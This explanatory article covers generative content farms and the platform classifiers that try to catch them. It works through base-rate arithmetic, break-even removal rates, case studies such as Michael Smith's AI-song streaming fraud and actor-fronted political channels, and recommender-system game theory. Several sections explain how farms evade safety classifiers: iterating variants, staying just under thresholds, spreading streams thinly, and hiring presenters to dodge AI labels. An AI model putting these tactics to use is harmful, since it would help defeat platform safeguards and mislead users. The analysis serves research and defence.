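# Co-adaptation between generative content farms and platform safety classifiers

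## What are generative content farms, and what are platform classifiers meant to do?

A generative content farm publishes AI-generated videos, music, news articles, books or images in bulk to earn advertising money, royalties, sales or clicks. Earlier content farms had to pay people for each item, but language models and video generators have cut the cost of an additional item to almost nothing. Platforms that carry this material, such as YouTube, Spotify and Google Search, rely heavily on classifiers, which are models that score how likely an item, account or group of accounts is to belong to a class such as spam. Farms watch which items earn money and which disappear, and change what they publish. Platforms then retrain their classifiers on recent data, including the farms' latest output. This repeated adjustment on both sides is called co-adaptation.

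Farms vary a good deal in size. JoJo Funland, a YouTube channel for small children, has released up to 50 new videos a day, according to the Columbia University workshop proceedings *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who did fieldwork among smaller producers of AI video in China found that a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month (ADM+S Centre, *Behind "AI slop"*, 2026).

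### Farms and their neighbours

AI-assisted creators use the same tools as farms, so the use of AI doesn't distinguish a farm from other channels. YouTube's chief executive reported that over a million channels used AI tools in December 2025, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026), which summarizes BBC reporting. YouTube's payment rules depend on what the creator adds. A channel can earn money if it uses AI to picture a character and a story that its owner invented, but not if it fills generic templates with AI material and adds no perspective of its own. Matt Halprin, the company's head of trust and safety, said the same technology that helps creators also enables "stuff that's kind of content farming", as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported. The difference is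 one of degree, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about how to classify someone who works alone and makes 50 similar videos a week with some care.

Influence operations differ from content farms in motive. In the second quarter of 2026, Google terminated 110 YouTube channels that attacked one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another, according to its *Influence operations bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). Google linked the channels to Chile. A campaign like that has a political goal and presumably somebody's budget, so losing advertising income may not affect it, whereas a farm stops when it loses money. Published counts often count both together. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, calls a site an "AI content farm" if AI produces a substantial portion of it, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote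 it. None of those criteria concerns money. Of the 3,006 sites NewsGuard had identified by March 2026, it linked 358, about 12%, to a single pro-Russian influence operation.

The boundary between generative farms and ordinary spam is less clear. Google defines spam in Search as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, and many farms do that. They differ from older spam mostly in how well the text reads on the surface. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, found a network of 1,408,437 pages on Google's free hosting service, 5.3% of the collection. Software had assembled the pages from scraped fragments about finance, news and unrelated questions, and some pages switched language halfway down. Duplicate detection missed the network, and the pages passed the language filter with high confidence. So even the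 old methods could make every page unique. But a human reader would reject one of these pages within a sentence or two, which is no longer true of much AI-generated text.

### What counts as slop

AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content made in quantity, which is close to Merriam-Webster's definition. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the word in 2024, instead emphasised that slop is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it" (quoted in MINT Research's *AI Slop*). By either definition, some AI-generated content is not slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) points out that human writing can also read like slop. Professional editors who annotated texts for the study made subjective judgements, but these tracked usefulness, accuracy and style fairly consistently. Existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce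 the editors' judgements, which suggests that it would be hard to build a classifier that detects slop directly.

Scholars also disagree about whether slop is bad. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, describe slop as content that looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced. They argue that it meets a real demand, because people want more content, and more specialised content, than humans can supply. Their example is a child who would enjoy a video of their own father dancing in his underwear. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that a private joke for one child isn't mass-produced, and that platforms create much of the demand by designing interfaces to keep people watching. They seem clearly right about the example, which is a use of generative AI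 but not one that would interest a content farm. Users are divided too. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and included the disagreement in their definition, calling slop "audience-contested".

Richard Jean So and Hoyt Long, who were also senior authors of *Why Slop Matters*, have since described slop as a condition of society in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (2026), according to fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the article. They argue that AI content has become so plentiful, and so competent on its surface, that the signs people once used to judge quality no longer work. The harm or value of an item then depends on who made it, who engages with it and why. This is an objection to classifiers that filter synthetic items as if they were pollution, because those classifiers look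 for harm in the item itself, while So and Long think most of the harm lies elsewhere.

This is a strong argument against classifying slop as such. A family could post a clip of a dancing cat as a joke, and a farm could post an identical clip as its four-thousandth upload, so the pixels alone can't distinguish them. The argument is weaker against a classifier that targets farms, because publishing in bulk for money is itself a fact about context, and it leaves traces such as the pace of uploads or the similarity between videos. Written rules have moved in this direction. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether software or people make them. But the traces are still only proxies for motive, and a prolific honest creator can leave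 the same ones.

### Remove, rank, pay

A platform makes up to three decisions about an upload: whether to remove it, how prominently to rank it, and whether to pay for it. Article 3 of the EU's Digital Services Act includes removal, demotion and demonetisation in its definition of content moderation. YouTube describes its approach as "remove", "reduce", "raise" and "reward", where "reduce" and "raise" both concern ranking. The ranking system is the model that selects which content to show each user, usually based on predicted engagement.

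A farm's income from an item is roughly the chance that the item stays up, times the views it collects, times the money per view. If any of these is zero, so is the income. Every farm therefore needs its items to avoid removal and to get some help from ranking, which determines how much they can earn. Only some farms also need the platform to pay them. Weedon and colleagues note that many of the surreal "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that spread on Facebook in 2024 came from spam networks that built up engagement and later sent users to ad-heavy or scam websites. Such farms can make money without payments from the platform.

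For farms that do depend on platform payments, losing that income can be as final as removal, and it is an easier penalty for a platform to justify. Under the guidance that took effect on July 16, 2026, YouTube can leave a channel's repetitive videos online but stop paying for them. Removal also tends to come late. The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026) reports that by January 2026 YouTube had taken down 16 large AI channels, after they had gathered more than 4.7 billion views.

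### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier produces a score, and the platform chooses a threshold, the score above which it acts. Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall is the share of violating items that the platform flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that it flagged correctly.
- A false positive is a legitimate item or account that it flags wrongly.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate items that end up as false positives.

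Raising the threshold spares more legitimate creators but lets more farm material through. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and other Google engineers, describes this tradeoff in a system for finding farm accounts on video platforms. The engineers set thresholds high to avoid punishing people who use AI legitimately. For stories read by synthetic voices, the classifier reached 95% precision with 83% recall. For sexual material, keeping precision at 95% reduced recall to 68%.

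This example combines that 83% recall with three illustrative numbers: a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a total of 1,000,000 uploads, and a farm share of 2%. The platform catches 16,600 of the 20,000 farm uploads and wrongly flags 4,900 of the 980,000 others, so 77% of the 21,500 flagged items came from farms. The next case keeps the same classifier but raises the farm share to half of all uploads.

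| | Farms at 2% of uploads | Farms at 50% of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Farm uploads | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Caught | 16,600 | 415,000 |
| Missed | 3,400 | 85,000 |
| Other uploads | 980,000 | 500,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 77% | 99.4% |

Precision jumps because it depends on the base rate, the share of farm items in the whole stream. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

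precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

In both columns, the classifier is 166 times as likely to flag a farm item as a legitimate one (0.83 divided by 0.005). In the first column, legitimate items outnumber farm items by 49 to 1, so many of the flags are wrong even though the classifier rarely flags a legitimate item. In the second column, the two kinds of item are equally common, and very few of the flags are wrong.

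Precision can improve while things get worse for users. The right-hand column has better precision but 25 times as many missed farm items. A precision figure from a test also doesn't carry over to a live platform unless the mix of items is the same, and Mathur and colleagues don't report the mix behind their 95%. If half the test items were violations, 95% precision at 83% recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 4.4%. At a 2% base rate, the same classifier would have a precision of only about 28%. This calculation is hypothetical, and their system has further safeguards.

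### Two optimisers

The worked example held the classifier's error rates fixed. In practice they drift even when the classifier is unchanged, because of distribution shift, a change in the data a classifier sees after training. The growth of farms from 2% to 50% of uploads is one such change. The items can also change. If farms alter their videos until recall drops from 83% to 40%, then at the 2% base rate the platform catches 8,000 farm uploads instead of 16,600, and precision falls to 62%. If honest creators also start using the same synthetic voices and the false-positive rate doubles to 1%, precision falls to 45%.

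Most classifiers face some distribution shift. For example, a hospital that buys new scanners changes the images that its tumour classifier receives. Platform classifiers also cause part of the shift they face, because farms, unlike tumours, respond to the classifier. Mathur and colleagues describe operators who keep modifying synthetic material to stay just below the threshold for a violation. Google's *The Synthetic Gap* describes networks that spread unique, localised variations, which make static detection ineffective.

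Both sides can be treated as optimisers. The farm takes the classifier as given and looks for the most profitable output, which it can find without any theory by posting many variants and copying whichever ones earn. At 83% recall, if the platform removes 83 of every 100 farm items before they earn anything, the farm has to make about six items for each one that survives. Six items still cost very little when each costs almost nothing, though lost accounts are a more serious expense. The platform takes the farm's recent behaviour as given and retrains its classifier to reduce a weighted sum of missed farm items and false positives. Because the training data comes from the past, the classifier is always fitted to the farm's earlier behaviour. The platform's motives are also mixed, since Li and Banks observe that the large social platforms fund slop through their creator payments and build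 their own AI generation tools.

Whether such a contest is "stable" depends on which of three meanings is used. The first is that the classifier stops changing, so retraining it on new data gives the same model. The second is that the harm reaching users stays bounded, however often the platform has to rebuild its defences. The third is that the cost of defence stays bounded.

A classifier can stop changing while harm keeps growing. This could happen if farms found a style that no classifier could tell from legitimate work, because retraining might then return the same useless model every time. Harm could also hold steady for years under a filter that engineers rebuild every night. Constant recall doesn't limit harm if farms can add volume at will. The 3,400 missed items became 85,000 without any loss of recall. A platform could keep harm down by spending more each year on computing and human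 reviewers, or by lowering its threshold and accepting more false positives. The burden of defence must count those false positives, even though they fall on wrongly flagged creators rather than the platform.

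## How do content farms adapt, and what does adapting cost them?

A content farm adapts by repeated trial and error. It generates variants of a video or song, publishes them across several accounts, checks the view counts, payouts and removals, and makes more of whatever stayed up and earned money.

Suppose a farm posts 1,000 videos, 100 from each of ten templates. The classifier catches 99% of the videos from nine of the templates but only 50% from the tenth, for reasons the operator never learns. On average 59 videos survive, and 50 of those come from the tenth template. If the farm makes its next 1,000 videos by copying survivors at random, about 85% will use the tenth template and about 425 will survive. The classifier's recall has dropped from 94% to 57% in one round without any change to the classifier.

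This is optimisation in the same sense as plant breeding. Breeders improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, because variation and selection were enough.

DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, describes 26 news channels in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). The channels published in English and Russian, and near-identical videos appeared on different channels. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan, then switched together to Ukraine. Some later switched to Iran. DFRLab thinks the pattern fits an operator testing which conflicts draw the most engagement. It would also fit an operator who follows the news, though the channels dropped their old subjects more completely than a newsroom would.

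Individual videos got from a handful of views to millions, and a single channel accounted for more than a billion of the network's 1.8 billion views. A farm can tolerate many unpopular videos because each one costs so little to make. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes the same approach among creators who mass-produce material in the hope that a few pieces will go viral. Human supervision of the news channels was apparently light, since some video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. A few channels disappeared during the research while similar ones appeared, and 23 of the 26 were still active on March 23, 2026.

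### How a format spreads

Operators also copy each other. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Pages with no visible connection used captions such as "Made it with my own hands", and at least 43 Pages posted AI-generated houses or cabins. A single Page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then wood carvings. Several Pages that predated easy image generation had switched from clickbait links to AI images. DiResta and Goldstein suggest the operators may have believed Facebook's ranking system favoured images.

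The study probably overstates how common copying was, because the researchers found many of the Pages by searching for repeated captions. They also didn't interview any operators, so their account of the motives is partly guesswork. But the captions are clear evidence of copying, which matters because an operator who has never tested anything can use what others learned from their tests.

In a more recent case, the seller, a supplement brand called Rosabella, had reason to encourage the copying. According to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory*, published in July 2026, a creator named Harry Chang took a script from another TikTok account, adapted it to Rosabella's product, and had AI-generated characters perform it. The video got 1.3 million views. Chang then explained how he had made it in a YouTube tutorial, and claimed in the title that the video had earned him $67,420.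 Other accounts went on to post hundreds of similar videos. Rosabella's founder said in a promotional video that the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month, and a job advertisement called for ten AI videos a day based on "proven formulas".

These creators earned commission on sales instead of a fee per view. If TikTok removes a video or closes an account, the creator loses the work and the seller has paid nothing for it. The seller therefore gains from each additional person who tries the format, even if most make no money. A competitor, Humann, has sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that Rosabella coached creators through a private chat server and that the videos featured fake doctors. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not plausibly shown that Ambrosia induced or contributed to what the creators did.

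Formats can spread very fast. *After One-Click Video* (2026), written by professional short-video makers, describes a method that became popular after a new language model was released on September 22, 2026. The model writes a program that draws an explainer video frame by frame, without a video generator. Within a week, an industry newsletter wrote that such videos had "taken over the timeline". Platforms have published no figures for them, so the only evidence of how common they became is practitioners' impressions.

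A format can persist after a platform removes the farms that use it. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) identified AI news channels aimed at Canadians, most of which YouTube suspended. In 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy reported on 20 inauthentic YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession, one of the themes of the earlier channels. The operators of the later channels may be entirely different people, and some may have had political aims.

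When hundreds of accounts copy the same content, they compete for the same viewers and become easier to find. DiResta and Goldstein, for example, found the Facebook Pages through the same captions that had worked so well there.

### A hundred attempts

Cheap generation lets a farm try again after each failure. If a filter catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. So at least one gets through with probability 63%. With 300 attempts the probability is 95%. More generally, if each attempt gets through with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

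1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, the farm needs 1,000 attempts instead of 100 for the same 63% chance of getting at least one through. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, that costs a dollar. Volume isn't much of an obstacle either. Inception Point AI, a podcast company, was producing 3,000 episodes a week, according to *Dream machine* (2026).

This arithmetic is weak because it treats the uploads as independent. A farm's uploads usually share templates, scripts, voices and accounts, so a classifier that catches one is likely to catch the rest. In the extreme case, where all 100 uploads are so alike that the classifier catches all of them or none, the chance of getting anything through is 1%, not 63%. If the farm uses ten distinct templates and makes ten near-copies of each, the chance is just under 10%.

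An average of one upload per 100 gets past the filter in all three cases, regardless of how similar the uploads are. A farm with varied uploads regularly gets a small number through, while a farm with uniform uploads nearly always gets nothing through and occasionally gets everything through. The second pattern is riskier for the platform than one would expect from the 1% average, because a farm that finds a gap can upload large amounts of material through it until somebody notices.

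Accounts in real farms are far from independent. In the summer of 2026, Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, compared 622 transcripts from a network of political YouTube channels and found that two of the channels shared 304 script segments, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. After journalists named 13 channels in the network, YouTube terminated those and seven related ones, Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports. Caleb Chan, whose companies hired the performers, had earlier posted on X that he "lost 95% of my channels in January". If accounts failed independently, losing that many in one month would be extremely unlikely unless the platform was removing nearly everything anyway.

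But farms also learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. The formula holds q fixed, so it understates the chances of a farm that pays attention to what gets removed.

### The break-even removal rate

Getting something through a filter isn't the same as making money. A simple model gives the removal rate at which a farm stops being worth running. Let r be what an average upload earns, c what it costs to make, A what it costs to replace a lost account, and h the chance that any given upload leads the platform to remove the account. The average profit per upload is r − c − hA, so the farm profits while

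h < (r − c) / A.

The figures below are hypothetical. At first, an upload earns 5 cents, costs 4 cents to make, and puts a $4 account at risk.

| | r | c | A | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly generation | $0.05 | $0.04 | $4 | 0.25% |
| Cheap generation | $0.05 | $0.001 | $4 | 1.23% |
| Free generation | $0.05 | $0 | $4 | 1.25% |
| Cheap, earnings halved | $0.025 | $0.001 | $4 | 0.60% |
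| Cheap, account cost doubled | $0.05 | $0.001 | $8 | 0.61% |
| Cheap, both changes | $0.025 | $0.001 | $8 | 0.30% |

When generation is expensive, the farm makes only a cent of profit per upload, and the platform can wipe that out by removing an account once in every 400 uploads. Cheap generation raises the profit to 4.9 cents, so the platform has to remove an account about once in every 82 uploads. Even free generation would raise the required removal rate only from 1.23% to 1.25%, because the farm's profit can't exceed what an upload earns. Halving earnings per upload or doubling the price of an account still cuts the required rate by about half, and doing both brings it most of the way back to one in 400.

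In the model, an account has to last about 82 uploads to recover its $4 cost, so posting faster shortens the time it must survive. A channel that posts 50 videos a day, as JoJo Funland has at times, would reach 82 uploads on its second day.

A platform that blocks individual videos but leaves the account alone is in a much worse position. Each blocked video costs the farm only c, so the farm profits as long as the share of videos that gets through, multiplied by r, exceeds c. With costly generation, blocking 20% of uploads before they earned anything would have eliminated the farm's profit. With cheap generation, the platform has to block 98%, and if the cost falls by another factor of ten, it has to block 99.8%. The claim that further falls in c hardly matter therefore depends on the farm losing something valuable when the platform catches it.

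It also shows that the 63% figure doesn't imply a profit. With these numbers, 100 attempts against a 99% filter cost 10 cents and produce an average of one survivor worth 5 cents, so the farm loses money on average. But earnings are very uneven, as the single channel with a billion views shows, and a farm whose rare survivors do well could come out far ahead.

The least realistic part of the model is probably the fixed price of an account. A new account might cost a few dollars, whereas a channel with a million subscribers could take months to rebuild. Some farms have avoided that work by taking over audiences that other people built. In DiResta and Goldstein's study, 46 of the 120 Pages had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. It was renamed "Life Nature" at the end of December 2023 and gained more than 300,000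 followers within days, a jump the researchers considered suspicious. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page.

A farm can also lose linked accounts all at once. If one removal exposes 20 of them, as happened to the political network on YouTube, the farm loses $80 instead of $4, and the break-even rate in the cheap-generation case drops to 0.06%. The farm can guard against this by keeping its accounts separate, but then it gives up much of the saving from shared scripts and templates.

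### Paying for a human face

Sometimes a farm gets past a filter by spending more on each item. New York Reports, a YouTube channel that began posting in 2026, first used an AI-generated presenter for news about the city's supposed collapse. It later switched to what sounded like a real narrator over repetitive stock images, according to Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*. YouTube removed the channel for spam after Semafor asked about it.

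Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, found that Chan's network hired actors through freelance sites to read scripts that appeared to come from language models. One listing offered $26 per video. The actors posed as independent commentators, most of them outraged by Democratic politicians. Riddance concluded that the network used actors to avoid YouTube's labels for AI-generated video, which are triggered by synthetic faces and voices. Its researchers also noted that video models are still poor at producing a convincing person talking straight to camera, so the network may have used actors partly because they made better videos.

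The network monitored its results closely. Tani found an internal dashboard that tracked videos across several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem". A host called Felmon had been attacking Donald Trump on a linked channel until May 2026, when fewer of his videos were becoming popular and the channel stopped posting. A few weeks later he appeared on New York Reports, attacking Democrats. Chan also posted on X that he had tested a theory about YouTube's trending system nine times. Nine trials don't establish much about a system that changes constantly, but guessing can still be profitable because a farm loses very little when it guesses wrong.

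Chan disputes part of this account. He told Semafor that his company was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff, that it used no synthetic presenters, and that it had no connection to New York Reports. After YouTube's terminations, he confirmed the details of the reporting but presented himself as an opponent of "hypocritical socialists" rather than someone motivated by advertising money.

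Hiring the actors raised the cost of a video from almost nothing to at least $26. If that rate applied to all 622 videos whose transcripts Riddance analysed, the actors cost about $16,000 in total. If those videos also accounted for all of the network's 45 million views, that is about 36 cents per thousand views. Tani estimates that a small media organisation with that many viral videos could make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, so YouTube's AI labels may have added a cost that the network could easily afford. A farm that earns 5 cents per video could not afford to hire anybody. Such labels may therefore drive out the poorest farms and leave the ones with the largest audiences. Those farms can also find new performers easily, because hired presenters, known in the trade as ghost creators, are "pretty replaceable", as Jeremy Carrasco of Riddance told Digiday.

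### Michael Smith's songs

In music, a farm can fake the listeners as well as the songs. Fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and have bots play them repeatedly, which was easy to spot because unknown songs suddenly had millions of plays. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, describes how AI now lets fraudsters upload enormous numbers of songs and play each one only a few thousand times.

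Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI as a cheap source of songs to get around detection systems that looked for too many plays per song. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, he calculated in October 2017 that his 1,040 bot accounts could produce 661,440 streams a day, worth about $1.2 million a year at half a cent each. But he owned too few songs for that many plays. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, and a partner called the first streams of its songs a "proof of concept". "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in a May 2019 email. The next month he asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could spread the plays more thinly.

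Songs were easier for Smith to get than fake listeners. His contract entitled him to between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue from them, whichever was more, so at the minimum fee a song cost between 20 cents and $2. For listeners, he had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts at some points. He paid people to type in the registrations and put $1.3 million into funding the accounts between about 2020 and 2023. In February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per stream. Spread over at least 200,000 songs, those royalties averaged no more than $60 per song.

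With margins like those, cheaper songs would have made little difference to Smith. Lower payments per stream or more expensive accounts would have hurt him. The streaming service Deezer has since combined the two by sharply reducing the royalties an account generates once it passes 1,000 streams. One of Smith's bots, at 636 songs a day, would have reached that limit on its second day.

Being caught did Smith little harm for a long time. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and told him in October that it planned to remove all his releases. A streaming platform accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied everything and kept going. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That averages out to about four times the daily rate he had calculated in 2017.

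Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6 (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Smith also agreed to return $8 million. Cooke calls it the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, and quotes an industry alliance's complaint that fraudsters perceive a "lack of a legal risk". Prison is a far heavier loss than any number of bot accounts, but how much it deters other operators also depends on how likely they think it is. One American conviction, for a scheme that ran from 2017 to 2024, probably hasn't made it seem much more likely.

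## Do recommendation systems reward mass-produced content?

Recommendation systems reward content that holds attention, and mass production is a cheap way to find out what does. Suppose a system ranks videos by expected watch time. A user has a 5% chance of clicking on a documentary and would then watch for 10 minutes. The same user has a 20% chance of clicking on a content farm's AI-generated story about a rescued dog and would then watch for 3 minutes. The expected watch time is 30 seconds for the documentary and 36 seconds for the dog story, so the system ranks the dog story higher. The farm has broken no rules, and the score doesn't account for how much work went into a video or whether the user will be glad to have watched it.

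A farm that posts dozens of videos needs only one of them to outscore the documentary, so its videos don't have to be good on average. Ranking systems also show new items to some users to learn how well those items perform, which is called exploration, so the platform does some of the farm's testing for free.

A platform can therefore recommend content that it is also trying to remove. The large AI channels that YouTube removed had already collected billions of views, many of them presumably from recommendations. According to Li and Banks, Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, has said that Facebook treats slop the same way as human-made content. People who like or share an AI-generated picture are shown more of the same. Li and Banks object that this leaves users to curate their own feeds, when all they can do about slop is avoid liking, commenting on or sharing it. *AI-Generated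 Algorithmic Virality* reports that in May 2025, four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers used AI-generated material in every video. Some of those channels showed signs of artificially inflated figures, so ranking may not explain all of their success.

### The creator game

Researchers model these incentives as a game between creators. Each creator chooses what to make, the ranking system divides users' attention among the results, and each creator's payoff is the value of the attention they receive minus the cost of production. A creator's best response is the content with the highest payoff given what everyone else is making. In a Nash equilibrium, every creator is already making their best response, so nobody can gain by changing alone and the content stops changing.

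There may be no such equilibrium. In an example that fits a proof in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018), two creators each choose one of three topics, and the platform shows each user whichever of the two they prefer.

| User | Likes best | Likes half as much | Has no interest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cooking | Cars | Cats |
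| Ben | Cats | Cooking | Cars |
| Cara | Cars | Cats | Cooking |

If one creator makes cat videos, the other does best with car videos, which win Ann and Cara. The first creator then switches to cooking videos, which win Ann and Ben. Cat videos beat cooking videos, so the second creator switches to cats, and the two keep changing topics forever.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is general. No recommendation system can guarantee an equilibrium if it always shows something and meets four fairness conditions, one of which is that the best match is the most likely to appear. Their solution is a system that sometimes shows nothing. It uses the Shapley value, a formula for dividing joint gains, and the probability that it shows any item equals the user's satisfaction with the best one available.

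When one creator covers cars and the other covers cats, with user satisfaction of 1 for a favourite topic and 0.5 for a second choice, each creator now reaches 1.25 users on average. Neither gains by switching topics, so the circling stops. But Ann, whose favourite topic is missing, sees nothing half the time, and the platform leaves one slot in six empty, which few companies that sell advertising would want.

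In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) model publishers who compete for credit in AI-generated search answers, and find that the selection rules that lead to stable outcomes don't necessarily maximise welfare. AI tools can also make stability harder to reach. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) models a game in which one creator's effort improves the AI tools that others use, so the others can make better content with less effort. This can lead to low effort, to content that keeps changing, or to a game with no equilibrium.

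### Broad appeal or a niche?

Creators also have to decide how widely to aim. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study a system that scores every video for every user. If s₁, s₂ and so on are one user's scores for the available videos, the chance that the user sees video i is

exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …].

The temperature τ sets how widely the system spreads exposure, which it may do to explore, for example. If two videos have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the better match gets 95% of the exposure when τ is 0.1 but 57% when τ is 1.

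Hron and colleagues show that more exploration favours broadly appealing content over specialist content. With little exploration, a video gets almost no exposure to users who even slightly prefer something else, so the best strategy is to be some group's favourite. With a lot of exploration, a slightly higher score brings slightly more exposure to everyone, so the best choice is close to the average user's taste. A platform that explores more to give newcomers a chance may therefore encourage bland content.

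The game always has an equilibrium if creators can spread their effort over many items, as farms already do, but may not have one if each creator must settle on a single item. The model assumes that creators know how their videos will score. The paper defends this assumption for YouTube by arguing that popular creators have detailed viewing data and learn by trial and error, which describes farms at least as well. Less realistically, the model also assumes that every item costs the same to make and that the ranking system never changes.

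Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, add production costs. A video of quality q costs q^β to make, where a larger β means costs rise more steeply with quality. If two groups of users have nothing in common, a video that suits both groups as well as a niche video suits one costs 2^(β/2) times as much. When β is 1, that is 1.4 times the cost for twice the audience, so everyone makes general-interest videos. When β is 3, it is 2.8 times the cost, so creators specialise. The switch happens at β = 2. Specialists can make a profit because they face less competition, whereas creators who all make the same kind of content compete their profits down to zero.

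Generative AI probably steepens the cost curve, since a passable video is almost free but an excellent one still takes human work. If so, the model suggests that farms will spread across many niches instead of all producing the same generic slop. It is less clear that they would keep their profits, because the model allows each producer only one item, while a real farm and its competitors can each enter hundreds of niches at once.

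### Clickbait and quality together

These models assume that a higher score means a happier user. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, creators can raise engagement by improving quality, which users like, or by using tricks they dislike, such as sensational headlines. The tricks take less effort, but users leave if their enjoyment falls below zero.

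In a simple version, engagement is quality plus tricks, and enjoyment is 1 plus quality minus tricks. Tricks are free.

| | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful creator, no tricks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Farm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful creator, maximum tricks | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 |

The farm outranks the honest, careful creator even though its viewers get nothing out of the video. The careful creator can win the audience back with slightly more than 0.2 of tricks, which would leave viewers' enjoyment close to 1.6. But a rival who makes equally good videos could then win by adding a few more tricks. This competition pushes tricks up towards 1.8, the most that viewers will tolerate, where they are no better off than with the farm's video. Viewers tolerate more tricks when the content is good, which is why Immorlica and colleagues find that quality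 and tricks rise together.

If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would put no effort into quality or tricks, and enjoyment would be 1. Users would therefore be better off than under engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users tolerate tricks equally and would get some enjoyment even from content made with no effort. When tolerance varies, engagement ranking can be better or worse for users than random recommendations.

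They also find that when users differ widely in tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because each creator aims at a small group and invests little in quality. Even a platform that cares only about advertising revenue might therefore earn more by ranking on something other than engagement. It can't observe quality directly, but it could ask some of its users about it.

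Making clickbait more expensive can also backfire. Creators keep using it and have less left to spend on quality, so the average quality of what users watch falls. This doesn't undermine the case for making it expensive to lose an account, which is a separate cost.

There is little real-world evidence for the model. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. In the personalised feeds, tweets that seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13. The researchers treated likes as a measure of quality, which is doubtful because a like is itself a form of engagement, and anger might attract likes directly.

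### Paying people to work by hand

If ranking encourages the wrong content, a platform could try to correct this by paying creators. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) examines whether bonuses could keep creators working by hand when the platform can't tell AI-generated items from human ones. In the model, each creator makes one item, either by hand or with a generator. Working by hand costs money and produces the kind of item the creator likes. The generator is free, but its output is drawn at random from the kinds of items it tends to produce. Creators have the same spread of tastes as consumers, so the ideal mix of content is what creators would make if they all worked by hand. An item earns less when there are more items of its kind.

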